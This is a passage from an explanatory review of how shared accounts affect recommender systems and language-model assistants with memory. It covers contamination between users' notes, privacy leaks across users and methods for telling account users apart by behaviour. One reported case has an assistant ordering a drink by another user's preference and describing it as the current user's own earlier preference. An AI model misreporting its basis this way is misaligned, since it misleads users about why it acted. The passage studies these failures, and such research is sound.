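Another account with the same ten horror films would have a similarity of 1 to an account used only by Tom. Its similarity to the shared account is 10/√(10 × 20), or about 0.71, and an account with only Ruth's ten dramas gets the same score. The service bases its predictions on a limited number of the most similar accounts, so drama fans may displace horror fans, whose accounts would help it recommend films to Tom.

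The item-based method avoids this step. It scores a new horror film using the similar films on the account, which are Tom's ten. Ruth's dramas are too different to affect the score much, so the prediction is about the same as it would be if Tom had his own account.

This resistance is limited because the method doesn't identify who is watching. It will give the horror film the same high score when Ruth turns on the television. As with matrix factorization, a test on past ratings may not reveal the problem. *Top-N recommendation for shared accounts* proposes adapting item-based filtering so that one list serves everyone on the account.

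Item-based methods also had trouble with varied accounts on smart TVs. *The Impact of Profile Coherence on Recommendation Performance for Shared Accounts* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2017) used a large viewing log from the manufacturer Hisense. It defined an account's coherence as the average similarity between the items in its profile. If a profile contains two of Tom's horror films, which have a similarity of 0.8, and one of Ruth's dramas, which has a similarity of 0.1 to each, its coherence is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.33. With only the horror films, it would be 0.8. Coherence affected the accuracy and diversity of the recommendations and how popular the recommended items were.

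That result fits the idea that mixing people matters even for item-based methods, but coherence measures the range of interests on an account, not how many people use it. One viewer with broad tastes could score lower than a couple who like the same programmes.

More recent systems try to separate the users of an account while making recommendations. *DisenReason* (2026) describes one that doesn't assume a fixed number of people per account. On four datasets, some with real shared accounts and some with synthetic ones, it improved on earlier systems by up to 12.56% on a measure of how high the right item ranks in a five-item list. The comparison was with the best existing methods, so the figure shows that they could be improved but doesn't measure how much recommendations suffer when people are mixed.

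### Harm to people who share with nobody

A recommender uses everyone's accounts to learn which items go together, so shared accounts can also affect what it recommends to people outside the household. If enough households have a father who watches science fiction and a son who watches cartoons on the same account, the system may learn that people who like science fiction also like cartoons. It may then start recommending cartoons to a man who lives alone and watches only science fiction.

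Jing, Lian and Wang (2025), in *Revealing, Analyzing, and Mitigating the Adverse Impact of Shared Accounts*, measured how mixed accounts affect recommendations for people whose own accounts aren't mixed. They used two sets of shopping records and one of short-video viewing, and treated each original account as one person. They left one group of accounts unchanged. In the other group, they swapped part of one person's history with part of another's, which mixed two people's behaviour while keeping the amount of data per account comparable. They then trained the same recommender with and without the swaps and tested it only on the unchanged accounts.

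Like matrix factorization, the recommender they used, LightGCN, gives every account and item a list of numbers. It also repeatedly blends each list with those of its neighbours. An item's neighbours are the accounts that chose it, and through them it also picks up something from the other items on those accounts. The strength of this indirect link between two items i and j is

link(i, j) = (sum of 1/size over all accounts with both items) / √(accounts with i × accounts with j)

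where size is the number of items on an account. Suppose 100 accounts contain a certain science fiction film, 100 contain a certain cartoon, and every account has ten items. If nobody has chosen both, the link is 0. If 20 family accounts contain both, it rises to (20 × 0.1)/100 = 0.02. Two science fiction films that appear together on 60 accounts would have a link of 0.06, so the false link is already a third as strong as a real one.

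The effect on the untouched accounts was large. The researchers held back the items each person went on to choose, and the table gives the share of those items that appeared among the top twenty recommendations. The last column is for a version of the recommender that also used text describing the items.

| Dataset | No shared accounts | With shared accounts | With shared accounts and item text |
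|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.0403 | 0.0240 | 0.0515 |
| Beauty products | 0.1164 | 0.0927 | 0.1108 |
| Short videos | 0.0632 | 0.0560 | 0.0616 |

Adding shared accounts reduced this score by 40% for clothing, 20% for beauty products and 11% for short videos. Jing and colleagues traced the losses to the learned positions of the items. In 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset and how many neighbouring items they examined, a relevant item that fell in someone's list had moved away from the things that person had already chosen. Irrelevant items that rose had usually moved closer.

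The researchers counteracted the false links by linking each item to the ten others with the most similar text. This helped because items with similar descriptions probably do belong together, whoever bought them. They could not delete the purchases behind the false links, because each purchase was genuine. For clothing, the repaired system performed better than the original system did without shared accounts. But the original had no access to the text, so some of the recovery may come from the additional information and not from undoing the harm.

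The percentages are not reliable estimates for a real service, because Jing and colleagues turned half of the accounts they could alter into shared ones in their main setting. They also planted 50 false pairs of popular but unrelated items by placing both items in each pair together on many accounts. Real households may mix less, or in ways whose effects partly cancel out.

There is evidence, though, that false associations occur without anyone planting them. *From Devices to People* (White, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) used real search logs to measure how much more often pairs of topics appeared in the same part of the day than chance would predict. It compared machines with one searcher to machines with several. For 90% of topic pairs, the association was stronger on the shared machines. The study didn't test whether this made anyone's search results worse, but it found in real data the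 kind of distortion that caused the damage in the simulation.

### What carries over to assistants

None of these experiments involved an assistant that writes answers from memory, so the percentages don't transfer. Some of the patterns probably do.

An assistant that searches its stored notes for those related to a new question does something similar to the task-related test, in which identity still mattered. Selecting notes by relevance would keep Tom's horror films out of Ruth's question about dinner, but not Anders's fondness for steak.

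The harm to strangers is less likely to carry over to assistants in the same form. If an assistant keeps each account's notes separate, a false association on Ruth's account stays there. It could spread if the provider trained a shared model on many accounts' histories. Even then, the harm might be smaller because a language model already has a good deal of information about which things belong together, as the recommender did from the item text.

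The finding on dominant users matters most for assistants because it affects whether a provider would notice the problem. Suppose Ruth makes 83% of the requests on her account and is happy with 90% of the answers, while Tom makes the other 17% and is happy with 40%. The account's satisfaction rate is 0.83 × 90 + 0.17 × 40, or about 82%, which looks acceptable, but the average of their two rates is 65%. Raising Tom's rate from 40% to 60% would raise the account's rate by only 3.4 percentage points, and a small drop in Ruth's rate could cancel that gain.

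A provider could avoid this by measuring each person's satisfaction separately. But if its records identify only the account, it can't tell which of the requests that left someone unhappy were Tom's.

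## What happens when a language model's memory mixes several people?

A rating profile averages the preferences of the people who share an account, while text memory can store each preference separately. If Anders mentions that he enjoys steak, the assistant can save that beside Ruth's vegetarianism, and both notes stay intact until the software rewrites or deletes one of them.

Even when a saved note keeps the content of a message, it can leave out who wrote it and the conditions under which it applied. Suppose Ruth writes that her mother is visiting on Friday and can't have milk, so dinner must be dairy-free. If the assistant saves "the user cooks without dairy", the note omits Ruth, her mother and Friday. The assistant may then leave the cheese off Tom's pizza, and it will also get Ruth's dinners wrong after her mother leaves.

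Three things have to happen before such a note does harm:

share of requests harmed = share that retrieve another person's note × share of those in which the model applies it × share of those in which it is wrong for the person asking

Most experiments on language-model memory measure only one or two of these factors, which helps explain why their results range from a few percent to over 70%.

### Right for one user, wrong for the next

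In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what they call unintentional cross-user contamination, in which information that is valid only for one user harms another user's result. In their opening example, three people use one assistant to query hospital records. The first asks for the number of patients last year and gets the right answer, 0. The second asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and correctly gets 2. The assistant saves that exchange. When the third person repeats the first person's question, the assistant wrongly answers 2, and nothing in the answer shows that it used someone else's definition.

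To measure the effect, the researchers ran each later task with and without the earlier user's exchange in memory. They used only tasks that the assistant completed correctly without the exchange, so they could trace a new failure to it. They wrote 34 exchanges, paired each with up to three later tasks, and ran every pair three times.

They tested two assistants. The first, EHRAgent, writes code to query two collections of hospital records, MIMIC-III and eICU. Its memory stores past questions, along with background knowledge and the code that answered them. The second works in a simulated Slack workspace, where it can see the full history of everyone's conversations.

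Yang and colleagues distinguish three types of contamination by what the assistant carries over:

- Semantic contamination changes what a term means. After one user asked the assistant to count microbiology cultures as lab tests, it included them in the next user's list of common lab tests.
- Transformation contamination changes how the assistant processes or presents a result. One user wanted a patient's hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero". The next user needed the number, which was 1, and got "nonzero".
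- Procedural contamination changes the method. A Slack user agreed that a count of people's activity should skip messages with links, which are usually automated. The assistant skipped them again when someone else wanted to rank users by all their messages.

Tom's request for short answers while using Ruth's account could cause the second type if the assistant also shortened a recipe that Ruth wanted in detail.

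The table gives the contamination rate, which is the share of later runs that the earlier exchange changed.

| Tasks | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59% | 69% | 44% | 60% |
| eICU | 89% | 67% | 64% | 71% |
| Slack | 83% | 20% | 67% | 57% |

These overall rates of 57% to 71% don't measure how often contamination happens in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the exchanges so that reusing them would cause errors, then chose related tasks to follow them. EHRAgent's memory also held only five entries, and the assistant retrieved four of them, so the relevant entry nearly always reached the prompt. The first and third factors in the formula were therefore close to 1, and the experiment mostly measured the second. If a household assistant retrieved a misleading note for one request in ten and applied it 60% of the time, 6% of requests would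 go wrong.

Both assistants ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models may also give different results.

Many of the failures would be hard to notice. On eICU, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that looked normal, and in the other 2% the assistant returned nothing. On MIMIC-III, where the database is more complicated and altered code is more likely to crash, 59% were wrong answers. Ruth would notice a steak recipe, but she might not notice that the assistant had left something out because Tom likes short answers.

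### Cleaning notes before saving them

Yang and colleagues also tried having a language model rewrite each exchange before the assistant saves it. The rewrite keeps the basic task, the facts and the useful steps, and removes personal preferences, formatting requests, special definitions and local procedures. If the model can't separate the two kinds of material, the assistant saves nothing.

This worked well for conversations but much less well for stored code. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% on Slack, from 71% to 33% on eICU, and from 60% to 41% on MIMIC-III.

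The clean-up failed on code because it removed a user's instruction from the text but left the code that carried it out. One user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed and wanted the answer without a plus or minus sign. The assistant wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The clean-up deleted the user's request about the sign but kept the code. When a later user wanted the change from the first reading to the last, which was −1, the assistant reused the code and answered 26.

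Some conventions would be easier to remove from code than others. Rounding may take a single function call that another program could find and delete, but a counting method can shape the whole solution, so there may be no single line to remove. Procedural contamination therefore fell only from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% on eICU. The assistant's reliance on old code also mattered. Transformation contamination fell from 67% to 7% on eICU, but only from 69% to 47% on MIMIC-III, where the assistant copied stored solutions more often.

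A household assistant that saves only sentences is closer to the Slack case. One that also saves working routines, such as a script for the weekly grocery order, could have the same problem as EHRAgent. If Ruth's assistant wrote that script without meat, deleting the saved sentence "the user is vegetarian" wouldn't add meat back to it.

The clean-up has a more basic drawback for a personal assistant, which is that it deletes personal preferences on purpose. A hospital can accept that, since it wants its shared memory to hold methods that work for everyone. But Ruth wants her assistant to remember that she is vegetarian. To keep that note for her and withhold it from Tom, the assistant has to identify who is asking.

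Deleting a note may not fully remove the information either. In *MemLeak*, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied facts that a single user had asked an assistant to forget. They could still recover 18.3% of these facts from related text that remained in memory and 12.0% from the user's other images.

### What people gain from a shared memory

Companies have a reason to pool memories, because one user's assistant may already have learned how to do what another user needs. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this benefit with ShareMem, a system that shares procedures between users but keeps each person's preferences in a separate store. For example, a shared procedure for ordering a drink might include a step to look up the preferred temperature, which the assistant then gets from the current user's own notes.

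The researchers compared ShareMem with a version in which each assistant had only its own user's procedures and preferences. They used four language models and three sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Measure | Gain from sharing procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Using websites | Correct steps | 2.4 to 4.1 points |
| Delivery, in-store and travel requests | Completed requests | 1.3 to 2.5 points |
| Writing code to a user's rules | Score out of 100 | 0.2 to 2.9 points |

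Sharing helped mainly when a user's own assistant lacked the relevant experience. On the website tasks, one model gained 4.1 points when users had no earlier experience of the site, 1.3 points when they had earlier experience for about half the tasks, and nothing when they had it for nearly all of them.

Access to the user's own preferences helped far more than access to other people's procedures. The same model completed 7% of the service requests with no memory and 27% once it could look up what the user liked. Adding other people's procedures raised this to 29%. An assistant that mixes up its users' preferences therefore risks losing the larger benefit.

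In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) show that a shared memory can improve an assistant's work and still lose each person's preferences. They gave each of five simulated users their own rules for written summaries, covering the file name, the date format, the order of sections and one type of markup to avoid. Users stated these rules only in the first of three rounds, so the assistants had to rely on memory in the later ones. The assistants ran on models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

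| Memory | Gain in task success over no memory | Preference checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11% |
| One store for everyone | 11.5 points | 11% |
| One store for everyone, including personal material | 13.2 points | 15% |
| A separate store for each user and assistant | 4.3 points | 80% |
| Notes sorted by who should see them | 12.8 to 16.3 points | 80% to 90% |

The program that wrote the notes in the second row didn't receive the personal parts of the conversations, so that row's results need careful interpretation. In the third row, the program received those parts and could name the user in a note, but the assistants still passed only 15% of the checks. MIXUA, the system in the last row, sorts each note into one of four groups: for one user with one assistant, for one user with any assistant, for one assistant with any user, or for everyone. It did best on both measures, but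 it had to know which user and which assistant had produced each conversation.

Wang and colleagues also gave assistants the wrong user's notes. Task success stayed the same, but the share of preference checks the assistants passed fell from as much as about 90% with the right notes to about a quarter. A company that tracked only whether its assistant finished tasks wouldn't detect the swap.

MIXUA has no group for notes that apply to some users but not all. A household needs one because a fact such as "we eat at seven" applies only to the people in that house.

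### Following someone else's preference despite the label

Hu and colleagues also tested a version of their system that let assistants look up other users' preferences, each labeled to show whose it was. The assistants' instructions described other people's preferences as weak hints and, for service requests, prohibited copying exact values from them into an order or booking. The system normally reserved seven of the ten places in each set of search results for the current user's preferences.

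The assistants sometimes followed the wrong person's preferences. One user's memory specified extra ice in a milk tea, but the assistant ordered it hot, as another user had previously done, and described this as the first user's own earlier preference. Another assistant booked a business-class flight to Seoul because a different user preferred business class, although the task required economy. In a coding task, the user's function names had to end in "_y", but the assistant wrote "fn_gcd_chx", following someone else's rule that names should contain "chx".

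To find out how common such cases were, the researchers audited failed tasks in which the assistant had seen other users' preferences. They counted a case only if the assistant had used a specific value from another user, nothing in the current user's preferences supported that value, and using it directly caused the failure. A language model screened the failures and then judged each suspected case three more times. The table gives the share of audited failures in which all three judgments confirmed the misuse.

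| Model | Service requests | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4-26B | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| All four | 3.5% | 3.4% |

The audit confirmed 235 cases among 6,809 failed service requests and 166 among 4,904 failed coding tasks. About 2.5% of all attempts at service requests, including successful ones, contained a confirmed case. The true rate may be higher, because nobody measured how many cases the first screening missed. If two positive judgments out of three are enough to confirm a case, the rates rise to 4.0% and 5.5%.

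These figures are far below the 57% to 71% that Yang and colleagues found, but the two experiments tested different things. Hu and colleagues labelled the preferences, gave the assistant the current user's own preferences as well, and didn't choose tasks to provoke a conflict. They also counted only failures they could trace to one specific value. They didn't test a version without labels, so we can't tell how many more mistakes the assistants would have made on an account like Ruth's, where notes about three people all refer to "the user". *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found a large gap between retrieval and use, in an experiment on stored logins. A mixed store supplied another user's login for 84.7% of the apps a task required, but assistants rarely acted on it.

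Other people's notes can do harm even when the assistant doesn't follow them, because they take up space in the search results. When Hu and colleagues removed the seven reserved places and ranked all preferences by similarity to the request, on average fewer than two of the ten results belonged to the current user, and performance fell. The service tests had dozens of users, so crowding would be less severe in a family. If Ruth, Tom and Anders each had the same number of relevant notes, each could expect about three of the ten places. But if Ruth had written 80% of the notes, Tom and Anders would have only two places between them.

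### When memory reveals one person's information to another

An assistant can give Anders a good answer and still tell him something Ruth wanted to keep private. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measures such unintended leaks with a benchmark of 265 invented workplace scenarios. Each fact in a scenario has one label for whether the assistant should use it for the task and another for which users may see it. For example, a manager scheduling a meeting may need to know that an employee is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the reason is a medical appointment.

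The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, in three arrangements: one assistant for the whole team, one assistant per person, and one per person with a central coordinator. Even with the best combination of model and arrangement, the assistants leaked information or failed to gather a required fact in almost 80% of runs.

In one test, giving AI assistants memory made them more useful but also exposed more private information. Each person had an assistant running on GPT-5.6 Sol, with a private memory store and access to a shared one. The assistants gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed with memory than without it. They also put fewer inappropriate facts into their messages to each other, partly because they sent fewer messages. However, the share of restricted facts that became available to the wrong user rose from 15–28% to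 36–50%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. A fact counted as soon as an assistant saved it where an unauthorized user's assistant could read it, so these figures measure exposure, not how often anyone learned a secret.

The assistants were much better at leaving out irrelevant facts than at leaving out private facts that seemed relevant. When one assistant could see everything, it passed on 0.2% of the personal details unrelated to the task, 36% of the private details attached to useful facts, and 43% of the facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. If Ruth's assistant behaved the same way, it would probably not mention Tom's chemistry homework when Anders asked about dinner, but it might well suggest a low-salt dish and add that the doctor had recommended it.

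Searching by meaning doesn't separate people reliably either. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a search of a store shared by several agents returned restricted information in 43.9% of 164 tests where it should have returned none. The search also missed 14.3% of the 28 entries it should have found.

Telling the model who is asking may not be enough to prevent leaks. *MemArena* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, notes from an owner's memory and questions from other people. Depending on the run, the model had no information about the person asking, only their name, or their name and how close they were to the owner. In every version, when the model should have withheld information, it revealed it 94% to 98% of the time. A larger model might do better, but preventing these leaks with this one would have required software to keep the restricted notes out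 of the prompt.

### One login and no user identities

All of these experiments on mixing people involve separate, known users who share a store of notes, unlike Ruth's household. Hospital staff and office workers normally have logins, so even if a system fails to record who wrote a note, its developer can add that information. When Ruth, Tom and Anders use one login, the system has no user identities to record.

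EHRAgent partly matches this situation, because its saved entries contain a question, background knowledge and code but don't record the author. But Yang and colleagues still knew which user each exchange came from, and they tested one planted exchange at a time. They didn't test months of mixed conversation that the software had summarized as one person's life. Group chats also involve several people, and *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) notes that systems designed for one user fail in distinct ways there. However, a group chat normally shows who wrote each message.

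Qian, Meng and colleagues (2026) had shared accounts and devices in mind when they ran what is probably the closest experiment, reported in *Personalizing LLM Agent Memory Using Biometrics*. They merged ten users' conversations into one store and attached face or palm data to every note. Before searching, their system removed all notes that didn't match the person asking.

With face data, the system's answers scored about 29 to 31 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers when the right person asked, and about 4 to 5 when a different person asked the same questions. The system kept most of one user's information away from another. But Qian and colleagues didn't test the merged store without the face or palm check, so their results don't show how much the mixing would have harmed the answers. They also paired existing conversations with images from public datasets, and nobody used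 the assistant at home.

No published experiment appears to have tested a language-model assistant whose users share one login and remain unidentified. In a direct test, researchers would send two people's conversations through one account without names, keeping their own record of who wrote what. They would let the assistant write its usual notes, then compare its later answers with those from two separate accounts.

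Such a test could find more contamination or less. A household has fewer people than the tests by Hu and colleagues, and its members may share many preferences. They may also ask such different questions that the software seldom retrieves the wrong person's notes. On the other hand, the assistant would have no labels showing who said what, and summarizing could make the mixture worse. On a single login, "vegetarian" and "enjoys steak" look like one person's change of mind rather than facts about two people, so software that keeps its notes up to date might delete the note that Ruth is vegetarian because Anders asked for a steak.

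## Can a system tell from behaviour who is using an account?

Even without names, an assistant has some evidence of who is using it. Ruth, Tom and Anders ask about different things, at different hours and in different words. Researchers have used such evidence to separate people who share film accounts, computers, smart TVs and music services. The work involves three tasks:

- Detection means deciding whether more than one person uses the account.
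- Counting means estimating how many people use it.
- Assignment, which is attribution proper, means crediting each action to one of them.

Assignment includes both sorting an account's past activity into groups and matching new activity to one of those groups. A recommender needs the matching because, as Yang, Sarkhel and colleagues point out, it has to identify the right person when it makes a recommendation.

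If the software miscounts the people using an account, it will also misassign their requests. If it counts only two users on Ruth's account, it has to file Anders's request for steak under either Ruth or Tom, however good its assignment method is. Software might also work out from behaviour that one person asks about both chemistry and horror films without learning that this person is Tom. That is enough to personalize an answer, but not to decide whether the person may see Ruth's medical notes.

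### Splitting a list of film ratings

Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2012), in *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, tried to tell people apart using only their film ratings, without times, names or viewing records. Their method starts with the list of numbers that matrix factorization assigns to each film.

Take the earlier example, in which each film has one number, q, from −1 for romance to +1 for action. On a graph of ratings against q, one person's ratings lie near a straight line. Tom's line is 3 + 2q and Ruth's is 3 − 2q. If each film has two numbers, each person's ratings lie near a flat plane instead, and longer lists give the same shape in more dimensions. The ratings on a shared account therefore lie near several planes, one per person. The service knows neither the planes nor who made which rating, so the algorithm estimates both by turns:

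1. Assign each film to person A or person B at random.
2. For each person, fit the plane that best predicts the ratings of the films assigned to them.
3. Move each film to the person whose plane predicts its rating better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the films stop moving.

Suppose the random start gives the lines 3 + 0.2q for A and 3 − 0.2q for B. For an action film with q = 0.8 and a five-star rating, A's line predicts 3.16 and B's predicts 2.84, so the film goes to A. A one-star film with the same q goes to B. The refitted lines are much steeper, and A's now resembles Tom's, so a tiny random difference has led to the correct split. No step can increase the total squared error, so the process settles, but it can settle on a wrong split that neither step improves.

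The method cannot always distinguish two people. Where the lines cross, at q = 0, both people would give three stars, so the rating doesn't show who gave it. If each person rates only their favourite genre and always gives five stars, a single flat line fits all the ratings, as it would for one person.

Zhang and colleagues also tried grouping similar films together, which could handle that last case. The best version assigned films to people slightly more accurately than the method based on planes, which suggests that the people sharing these accounts tended to watch different kinds of films. But the resulting profiles fit the ratings with about twice the error, and grouping was much worse at detecting shared accounts.

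### Real households and random strangers

Two profiles always fit an account's ratings at least as well as one, so a better fit doesn't prove that two people gave the ratings. Zhang and colleagues therefore labelled an account as shared only if adding the second profile reduced the error by more than a set amount.

To test this, the researchers needed accounts whose users they knew. They took 272 two-person households from a 2011 recommendation contest dataset, in which household members had rated films under separate identifiers, and merged each pair into one account. They also made 300 artificial shared accounts by pairing 600 Netflix users at random. Each test mixed the merged accounts with the same people's individual accounts, so a third of the accounts were shared.

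Detection was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen shared account gets a higher score than a randomly chosen individual one. Guessing gives 0.5. The method reached 0.77 for the households and 0.98 for the strangers.

Strangers are easier to separate because people who live together often have similar tastes, so a second profile adds little to the first. The Netflix test was also easier because the researchers chose its 600 individuals from accounts that their own methods had already classified as having one user, which removed many of the hard cases, and because each person had rated at least 500 films. We can't tell from the gap between 0.77 and 0.98 how much each advantage contributed, but the household figure is the better guide to Ruth's account.

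The researchers could identify about 70% of the shared accounts, but 40% of the accounts they flagged as shared had only one user.

Assigning films to people was harder. The groups have no names, so Zhang and colleagues scored each split under both possible labellings and kept the better score, which means even a useless split gets at least 50% of the films right. To measure how much higher a split could score by chance, they divided individual people's films at random between two fictitious users and ran the algorithm on those. In the household data, fewer than 5% of these fictitious pairs scored above 59%. Only 41% of the real households scored above that threshold, compared with 88% of the Netflix pairs that scored above the corresponding threshold for their data.

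An algorithm with poor overall accuracy can still make some assignments reliably. In one household the algorithm assigned only half the films correctly, but it was nearly always right about films that one profile predicted much better than the other. A cautious system could assign only those films and leave the rest in a common pool.

The researchers then looked for sharing among 54,390 real Netflix accounts, each with ratings for more than 500 films. One criterion, which weighs how much another profile improves the fit against the complexity it adds, flagged 17,558 accounts, or 32%. A stricter criterion, which required an improvement far outside the usual range, flagged 4,072, or 7%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because Netflix's data didn't record who rated each film.

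### Better favourites, worse averages

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether splitting an account improves recommendations. They built profiles from four fifths of each household's ratings and predicted the remaining fifth. One system used a single profile for the household and listed the six films with the highest predicted ratings. Another used the two profiles the algorithm found and listed the top three films for each.

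The split profiles captured 14% more of the films that the two people had rated highest, but the error in their predicted ratings was about 14% larger than the single profile's. Zhang and colleagues explain that household members rate most films similarly. Splitting doesn't help with those films, and it leaves each profile with fewer ratings to learn from. It helps with the few films that one person loves and the other doesn't, which matter most for a list of recommendations. A weighted average of the single and split profiles did better than either system on both measures.

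To predict each rating in the held-out fifth, the researchers used the profile of the person who actually gave it. The test therefore measures how useful the profiles are, but not how well a system would choose between them when someone turns on the television. A system can avoid that choice by listing three films for each person, but an assistant that must give one answer to one question cannot.

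### What the time of day reveals

Search logs contain richer evidence than film ratings. White and colleagues studied 576 million searches made on 1.75 million US machines between mid-2011 and mid-2013. The data came from the comScore panel, whose members recorded who was searching.

More than one person had searched on 56.5% of the machines. Two people had used 27% of them, three had used 14%, and four or more had used 15%. Each machine had an average of 2.39 users, close to the average US household size of 2.55. These figures predate much of today's smartphone use, and White and colleagues expected sharing to fall as people became more attached to their own devices.

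The researchers trained a model to detect shared machines from about 70 features. They also tested smaller sets of features separately:

| Evidence | Machines classified correctly |
|---|---|
| All features | 86.4% |
| All timing features | 85.5% |
| Topics | 83.2% |
| Time of day only | 82.7% |
| Sites visited and reading level | 82.7% |
| Amount and style of searching | 81.0% |
| Mentions of family or housemates | 64.5% |
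| Always answering "shared" | 56.5% |

Time of day alone did nearly as well as all the clues together. The most useful clue was how many four-hour blocks of the day contained searches. Several users tend to spread activity over more of the day, because people have school, work and sleep and can't all use one machine at once. In *User identification within a shared account*, Wang, Yang and colleagues similarly assumed that household members differ in when they watch internet television and what they like. An assistant could get this evidence from timestamps without analysing the conversations.

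When the model used mentions of a husband, child or roommate to flag a machine as shared, it was right 88% of the time, but it found only 43% of the shared machines. An assistant might learn more from such mentions, because people tell it more about their lives than they tell a search engine.

The full model's errors matter if a company acts on its classifications. Out of 1,000 machines in this panel, about 565 would be shared, and the model would identify 507 of those. It would also wrongly flag as shared 78 of the 435 machines that had only one searcher.

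The model was less exact at counting people. Its estimates were off by 0.64 people on average, compared with 1.48 for random guesses drawn from the overall distribution. Always answering "two" is a stronger baseline, which would be off by about 1.04 based on the panel's figures. The most useful clue also changed, to the share of searches on children's and teenagers' topics. Time of day became less helpful, perhaps because several people's schedules overlap too much to count them.

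### Matching a search to a person

To assign searches to people, White and colleagues divided each history into sessions, which ended after 30 minutes without activity. They trained a model to estimate whether two sessions came from the same person, using features such as the words, topics, search engine and timing. The software then sorted the first 90% of the sessions on each machine into as many groups as the estimated number of people. When someone began a new session, the software used the first search to find the most similar earlier session.

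The match belonged to the right person 74% of the time, compared with 48% for a system that doesn't try to separate people. A harder comparison is to assume that the most active person is always the one searching. The table shows the accuracy beside the most active person's share of the earlier sessions, and the last column gives the share of the chosen group that came from the person searching.

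| People on the machine | Matched to the right person | Most active person's share of earlier sessions | Chosen group that belongs to the searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (2 to 10) | 74% | 64% | 66% |
| 2 | 77% | 68% | 70% |
| 3 | 65% | 55% | 51% |
| 4 | 53% | 47% | 40% |
| 5 | 45% | 42% | 33% |
| 6 to 10 | 36% | 38% | 29% |

With two people, the software was about nine percentage points better than always guessing the dominant user would be if each person's search rate stayed the same. With six or more, it was no better. Guessing the dominant user is harder to beat when that person does a larger share of the searching, as in White and Awadallah's later sample. But a system that always assumed the dominant user was asking would never serve the others.

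The 74% was also measured under two favourable conditions. The researchers tested only shared machines that their detector had caught, and after finding the most similar earlier session, they looked up its true owner in the panel's records. A real search engine would have only the groups it had formed itself. The last column is therefore closer to how a personalized service would perform. On a two-person machine, the history it used would come from the right person 70% of the time on average.

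The strongest clue that two sessions belonged to the same person was how many weeks apart they were. This suggests that people use a shared machine for stretches at a time. The gap between sessions would help to identify Anders, who visits for a week, but would help less to tell apart Ruth and Tom, who use the same tablet all year.

### From people to "roles"

Music services have the advantage of knowing a lot about each song. In *Identifying Users behind Shared Accounts in Online Streaming Services*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2018) linked songs to their artists, albums, genres and release years, and linked songs to each other when someone had played them in succession. From this network, the software learned a list of numbers for each song, with similar lists for related songs. It averaged the lists for the songs in each listening session, then grouped similar sessions, determining the number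 of groups automatically. It matched a new session to a group after the first five songs.

The researchers tested the software on artificial accounts, made by merging the histories of Last.fm listeners, and on 88,399 real accounts from the Asian music service KKBOX. The scores below range from 0, when the groups are unrelated to the true users, to 1, when the groups match the users exactly.

| Task | Merged Last.fm listeners | KKBOX accounts |
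|---|---|---|
| Past sessions, number of users given | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Past sessions, number of users estimated | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| New sessions, number of users given | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| New sessions, number of users estimated | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Artificial accounts were again easier. The table also shows that assignment depends heavily on knowing the number of users, since scores fell by more than 40% when the software had to estimate it. If Ruth told her assistant that three people used the account, that might help more than a better algorithm.

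Another problem with the KKBOX scores is that Jiang and colleagues treated each device as a person, because KKBOX had no record of who was listening. Ruth's phone and laptop would count as two people, while everyone who used the family tablet would count as one. By this measure more than 75% of the accounts were shared, but that figure reflects how many devices people own. The software may have learned partly to distinguish where people were listening, such as the gym or the living room, rather than who was listening.

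Recommendations still improved. A system that gave 60% of the weight to the identified user and 40% to the whole account got its first recommendation right 8.5% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the best system that treated the account as one user. Combining the two also worked better than using either alone. Part of the gain may come from the five songs, which indicate what someone wants to hear now, whoever they are.

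Later work mostly stopped trying to identify people and instead used sequence models, which predict the next item from an account's past activity, taken in order. *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared Account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2019) divides each account's activity among hidden "roles", such as parent or child, because roles are fewer and easier to distinguish than individuals. It assumes that every account has the same number of roles. *Lightweight yet Fine-grained* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) matches each item to hidden users more closely, but also fixes the number of users in advance.

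*DisenReason* drops that assumption and estimates the number of users from the account's history. It treats the history like a sound recording, separating slow, steady patterns from short bursts, and combines these into a summary of the account. It then extracts one hidden user, subtracts that user from the summary, and looks for another in what remains, stopping when a new user closely resembles the previous one. But the researchers tuned the stopping point to make recommendations more accurate, and they report user counts for only ten accounts, without the true counts for comparison. The system may have found the number of profiles that best predicts viewing, which could differ from the number of people in the house.

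The real smart-TV data used in this line of research doesn't record who was watching, so researchers can check only whether a system predicted the next programme. A model could improve its predictions by learning that cartoons follow cartoons, without distinguishing a child from the parent sitting beside them.

Artificial accounts can also make a method designed for sharing look worse than it would on real ones. On the real TV accounts, the best earlier model designed for sharing beat ordinary sequence models on nearly every measure. On Amazon accounts that Sun and colleagues made by merging strangers at random, it lost to the best ordinary models every time. Sun and colleagues themselves call these merged accounts unrealistic. Strangers may be easy to tell apart by taste, but their merged histories lack the household routines that a good method may rely on.

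### Can chat text identify the writer?

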